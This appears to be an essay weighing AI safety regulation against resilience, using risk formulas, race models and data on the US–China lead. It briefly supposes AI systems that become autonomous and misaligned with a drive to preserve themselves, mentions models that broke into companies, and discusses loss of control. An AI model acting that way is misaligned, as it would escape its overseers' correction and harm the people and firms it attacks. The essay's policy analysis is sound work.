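A hacked company can usually recover, and most breaches don't spread to everyone. A pandemic is different because a single release of a virus may be enough to start one. If defenses had a 99% chance of stopping each attempt to release a dangerous virus, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. Fist and colleagues think AI helps attackers more than defenders in biology, because attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can provide, while defenders need factories, equipment and time.

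One proposal is to spend $80 million a year looking for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater, travelers and patients. If infections double every four days, one case becomes about 1,000 after 40 days and a million after 80, so finding an outbreak 40 days earlier could make containment possible. A vaccine would come much later. Even for COVID-19, the first Western vaccine authorizations came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Stockpiled respirators and better air cleaning would help sooner, because they work without anyone knowing which virus is coming.

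### Resilience instead of restraint, or both

Koonin would replace restraint with resilience. Besides defensive spending and narrow treaties, he recommends that labs keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and accidents for a government body to read. He wants public money for interpretability, the study of what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, because companies have too little reason to pay for knowledge that benefits everyone. He also wants the United States and its allies to stay at the frontier. He opposes requiring approval before release and calls rules that slow only Western labs "strategic abdication".

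His plan contains more restraint than this suggests. He praises bank-style examiners partly because they can require a company to reduce a risk before it becomes a public crisis. An examiner with that power could delay a model. Glasswing also depended on restraint. Its partners had a head start only because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from everyone else.

Bengio wants defensive AI but says it would not be a "silver bullet" alone, and he would also limit access to superhuman systems until their developers have shown they are safe. Koonin could reply that such limits bind only the law-abiding and leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers have. That is a serious problem for a long ban, but less of one for a staged release, in which defenders get the model first.

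They also have different dangers in mind. Koonin mostly writes about people and governments that misuse AI. If models improve gradually, defenders have months to prepare for each new ability. Bengio worries most that someone will find a better method and suddenly build a system far more capable than any other. Defenders would then have nothing comparable to use against it, and patches made with the previous generation of models might not hold. In that case, legal controls would have to take effect before anyone built the system.

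## Does a law that some evade still reduce risk?

A law that misses the most dangerous actors can still be worth passing if enough of the danger comes from companies it does reach. Suppose five frontier labs fall under a law and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next few years, while all the actors outside it have a combined 3% chance. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

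The world avoids a catastrophe only if all five labs and the outsiders avoid causing one. If their failures are independent, the total risk is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is each actor's own risk and Π means the product over all actors. Here that gives 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.97, or about 12.3%.

If the law cuts each lab's risk to 0.5% and does nothing about outsiders, the total falls to 5.4%. To raise the total, the law would have to push the outsiders' risk above about 10.1%, more than three times where it started. Other inputs give very different answers:

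| Risk from each lab | Risk from outsiders | Total before the law | Total after, if outsiders don't change | Outsider risk above which the law backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 2% to 0.5% | 3% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Falls from 2% to 1.9% | 3% | 12.3% | 11.9% | 3.5% |
| Falls from 0.2% to 0.05% | 20% | 20.8% | 20.2% | 20.6% |

In the last row, outsiders create most of the risk. The law makes each lab four times safer but barely reduces the total, so the government would do better to work on defenses or chip controls. A small increase in the risk from outsiders would also cancel the law's benefit. Koonin writes as if this were the real situation.

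Whether he is right depends on the danger. New abilities usually appear first in a few American labs, and the models that broke into other companies in the summer of 2026 belonged to such labs. For those abilities, the first row is a better guide. Once anyone can download a model with the same ability, outsiders account for most of the remaining risk, and rules on the labs do little to reduce it.

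The labs may also not fail independently, since they use similar methods and could all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where either all five labs fail or none does, their combined risk is only 2%. The law then cuts the total risk from 4.9% to 3.5%, and it backfires if its side effects raise the outsiders' risk above 4.5%, compared with 10.1% in the table.

On the other hand, outsiders steal and copy what the labs build. If better security at the labs also cut the outsiders' risk from 3% to 2%, the total in the first row would fall to 4.4%. Koonin argues that rules which bind only open societies will produce results contrary to their aims. For that to happen, the outsiders' risk would have to rise by more than the labs' risk falls, and he doesn't estimate either change.

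### Fewer people with access

In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio gave a formula for the risk of catastrophe and invited experts to supply their own numbers. It uses four probabilities, all for a world that passes no relevant new regulation:

- P(A) is the chance that within 10 years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- P(B) is the chance that, if so, somebody will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
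- P(C) is the chance that somebody will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong drive to preserve itself.
- P(D) is the chance that existing defenses will protect people anyway.

The risk is P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)), where A is the technology existing, B is misuse, C is misalignment and D is defenses holding. With invented values of 50%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the chance of misuse or misalignment once the technology exists is 70%, and the chance that defenses fail is 40%. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 14%.

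Because the formula multiplies its parts, halving any one of them halves the risk. If better defenses cut the chance of failure from 40% to 20%, the total risk would fall to 7%. If limits on access also cut the 70% to 35%, it would fall to 3.5%. Koonin's spending on resilience and Bengio's limits on access therefore complement each other.

Bengio's rule of thumb is that a thousandfold cut in access reduces the risk by almost as much. This is right when the risk is small. If 10,000 actors each have a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 0.1%, and cutting their number to 10 lowers it almost exactly a thousandfold.

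But suppose each of the 10,000 actors has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe is then almost certain, at 99.995%. With only 10 actors the risk is about 1%, so a thousandfold cut in access lowers the risk only a hundredfold, and the rule is off by a factor of 10. Removing the first few thousand actors changes almost nothing, because those who remain still make a catastrophe nearly certain. However, going from near certainty to 1% is a much bigger improvement than going from 0.1% to almost zero.

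A more serious problem is that determined criminals may be the ones who keep their access. Suppose a million people can use a dangerous model, but only 100 of them would misuse it, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of at least one catastrophe is 63%. If a law cut the number of users to 1,000 at random, the risk would fall to about 0.1%. If all 100 kept their access through stolen keys or smuggled copies, the risk would still be 63%, even though 99.9% of users had lost theirs. Stopping half of the 100 would cut the risk to 39%, and stopping 90 would cut it to about 10%.

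This selection problem is worse for misuse than for accidents, because someone who is merely careless has little reason to evade the law and will probably lose access. A limit on access should therefore reduce P(C) by more than P(B).

### Spending the lead

The claim that regulation handicaps the law-abiding is mainly about time. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend). A lead over China is one way to get that time. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months of that on safety.

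Amodei's proposed speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days for each much more capable model. Most estimates now put Chinese models six to nine months behind, so one 60-day wait is about a quarter of the lead.

In the worst case, each wait delays American progress by its full length while Chinese labs continue at the same speed. Halden, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, takes 120 days to build each generation of model. The table shows how soon a lead would run out if the whole American industry worked like Halden.

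| Length of each wait | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Gone after 3 waits, in about 18 months | Gone after 6 waits, in about 3 years |
| 90 days | Gone after 2 waits, in about 14 months | Gone after 4 waits, in about 28 months |

These figures are an upper bound on how fast the lead would shrink, because developers can keep working with their older models during a wait. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop and wants a longer slowdown than Amodei does, tries to estimate the real delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He assumes that the waits begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model. His median projections are that they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months,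 though the ranges around both are very wide. If the medians are about right, the waits would use up much of a six-month lead but not all.

As ChinaTalk argues, Chinese labs would probably slow down too if they had fewer new American models to learn from. But Amodei's wait covers only using a model in AI research. The company could still sell the model to the public in the meantime, and Chinese labs could distill it. A regulator that wanted to protect the American lead could also delay the model's release.

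Chip controls could matter even more. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship could slip to mid-2027. Z.ai's next flagship is already late, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation.

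Suppose all Chinese labs slowed to half speed. Halden takes 120 days to build a model and then waits 90 days, so it makes 120 days' worth of progress every 210 days. Its Chinese rivals would make 105 days' worth in that time, so the American lead would grow slightly despite the wait. The lead would hold as long as Chinese labs worked at no more than 57% of their former speed, or 67% if the wait were 60 days.

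It would be rash to count on this. The estimate for Moonshot comes from one unnamed person and assumes a complete cutoff. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some overseas data centers already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue, and that the Commerce Department will judge each case separately. Paul Triolo, a consultant it quotes, says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. He expects 2027 to show whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

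In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) makes a stronger case for slowing down. He thinks the main American advantage is computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese competitor, which he estimates would let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. American labs could therefore give up part of their lead to improve safety and then match China's speed with a fraction of their computers. So far, though, the gap between the two countries' models has stayed fairly steady, which suggests copying has made up for much of China's disadvantage in research.

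Parrack also points out that accidents cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A slower schedule might have prevented some of these, though he can't show that it would have. But caution can cause a developer to lose ground too. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

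The handicap is therefore real, but the United States can tolerate a few months of it, especially while chip controls hold. Pausing alone for several years would be too much. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take that long, so he wants the United States to pause soon and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would have the country resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

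### What models of AI races find

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes an influential 2016 mathematical model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A lower level improves its chance of winning, but the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to the level it chose. When one competitor cuts safety, the others have a reason to do the same.

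That 2016 model assumes that a disaster hurts everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that a developer who cuts corners bears the setback alone, which would give that developer more reason to be careful. The 2016 assumption is more realistic for a pandemic or a loss of control.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much a common rule could help. It considers three labs competing to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all three accept a common limit on the share of computing power they use to make their models more capable, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. If only one lab accepts the limit, its rivals slow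 down only partly and most of the benefit disappears.

Requiring safety work without limiting speed reduces the risk much less. Even if every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario and doesn't present them as forecasts. The comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages, and it supports a binding domestic rule on speed if there is no foreign competitor.

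Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind the leader. Each month the follower does its own research and closes about a tenth of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. At first this learning provides 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, which is another reason for chip controls.

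The same paper also contains the best formal support for the objection. When the follower keeps racing, a domestic rule that sets a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the world's chance of one. So does a domestic rule that makes a lab wait before using a new model for research, which is very close to Amodei's waiting period.

Development in this model speeds up so much that the second half of the progress takes only about three of the 18 months. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, so the follower can catch up when the systems are most dangerous, leaving two countries with systems that could cause a catastrophe. Rules that reserve a minimum share of computing power for other work spread the delay over the whole period. Lifland, who supports waiting periods, also favors capping the computing power that companies use for AI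 research.

Gan's result shows that a rule can make every regulated lab safer and still make the world more dangerous, and that this can depend on whether the rule slows development early or late. It doesn't show that Amodei's proposal would backfire. The follower in the model races whatever the leader does, and its safety research is only half as productive as the leader's. Slowing the follower's research, or making it harder to copy the leader, gives the leader more time.

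An agreement between the two countries would avoid this problem, but only for a time, because both sides' computing power keeps growing during a pause. The longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that cheated would need to reach the frontier. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. That is roughly the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

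Whether a government would want to pause depends on how bad it is to come second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, and one would be certain to win if it raced while the other paused, but racing carried a 15% chance of disaster. Its expected payoff from racing would be 0.85, compared with 1 − W/2 if both paused, so pausing is better when W is below 0.3. A government should therefore prefer to pause if it thinks the loser would still do fairly well, rather than be dominated by the winner, and would otherwise race.

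*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. It adds that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is much harder across borders.

Delaying an agreement may also make it harder to reach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose abilities can exceed a slowly rising safety threshold. When the firms are equally capable, they both pause if they are only a little above the threshold, but race if they are far above it. Hidden abilities make restraint harder to sustain, so regular inspections could help even if they didn't directly slow anyone down.

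### Does the work move elsewhere?

Regulation has driven some industries abroad. China hosted close to half of the world's Bitcoin mining when it began a crackdown in the spring of 2021. By January 2022, the American share had more than doubled to 38%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. China's share fell to zero in the official figures, then returned to about 21% as miners kept working in secret. Miners could move abroad easily because they needed only their machines and cheap electricity, and had no local customers to lose.

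When work moves beyond a regulator's reach, the risk can move with it. The United States protected Americans by tightening its limit on airborne lead in 2009, but more used car batteries then went to Mexico for recycling. Economists later found that low birth weight had become more common near the Mexican plants.

But many industries stay and adapt. Air pollution from American factories fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008 while their output grew. The economists Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found that this happened mainly because factories made the same products in cleaner ways, and that changes in what the country manufactured mattered much less.

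In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) goes further and argues that investment flows toward regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. One study he cites found that financial startups raised 15% more money after entering a regulatory sandbox, a program in which a regulator lets companies test products under supervision. This is weak evidence about licensing, since sandboxes are usually designed to help startups. He also credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, though both had other advantages, including subsidies.

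Opponents of regulation sometimes cite biotechnology. BioSpace's *China poses increasing security risk as US biotech innovation edge erodes* reports that China overtook the United States in the number of clinical trials about six years ago, after it streamlined its rules. But China also pursued a 20-year strategy to dominate the industry, and the United States recently cut research funding. The article doesn't show that American safety rules drove the trials away.

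Frontier labs would lose more by leaving than Bitcoin miners did, and American export law would still cover many of the chips they wanted to use abroad. A lab is more likely to move one risky activity, such as a training run or a hacking test, to a foreign data center, much as the batteries went to Mexico. A law could prevent this by applying to the company wherever it operates.

Chip controls have already caused some displacement. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe. But Moonshot was already outside American regulation, and no American lab is known to have moved abroad to escape a safety rule.

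In the first row of the risk table, the law would still reduce total risk if one or two of the five labs moved abroad. Suppose each lab that left doubled its risk from 2% to 4%, while each lab that stayed cut its risk to 0.5%. The total would fall from 12.3% to 8.7% with one departure and to 11.9% with two, but would rise to 15% with three. If the law barely reduced risk at the labs that stayed, a single departure could be enough to increase the total. Displacement is therefore a good reason to check where companies train and test their models, but there is little evidence that it would outweigh the benefits of an effective law.

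### False assurance

False assurance would do the most harm under a weak law, like the one in the second row of the risk table, which lowers each lab's risk only from 2% to 1.9%. If legislators believed that law had solved the problem and spent less on defenses, the outsiders' risk would only have to rise from 3% to 3.5% to cancel the benefit. It would take a much larger rise to cancel the benefit of an effective law.

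Some safety measures do much less than their publicity suggests. Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's projections suggest that this would delay the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the delay would be slightly longer. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the pre-training delay, since the company is the only source for both the old and new dates.

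The delay may still have been useful. Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Those repairs could make its models harder to steal. But a legislator who read only the headline might mistakenly think the delay had postponed dangerous AI by six weeks.

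A law could create the same impression on a larger scale, which is partly why Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project oppose approving models one by one. Mowshowitz says the major labs already test their models before release, so requiring tests adds little unless a bad result has consequences. This criticism applies to the White House accord, which calls for audits but has no penalties. In Gan's model of competing labs, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

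Koonin's own preference for regulating use may have a similar weakness. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general system, specialists that adapt it for particular uses, and a law that sets the minimum each must invest in safety. In this model, a weak minimum can make the final product less safe. For example, if the law requires only the specialists to do safety work, the original developer may do less of its own and rely on theirs.

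There is little sign yet that AI laws make governments neglect other measures. After California's law took effect in January 2026, the federal government still tightened its chip controls, set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and opened talks with China. A more comprehensive law could have a different effect, so this example shows only that such neglect isn't inevitable.

Koonin says that the difficulty of verification "does not make domestic oversight pointless". He thinks oversight can make domestic companies more open and accountable but can't constrain AI development worldwide, and that a policy that confuses the two aims will achieve neither. Congress could guard against this confusion by requiring the regulator to publish separate estimates of the risk from the companies it oversees and from everyone else, so that progress on one could not hide a lack of progress on the other.
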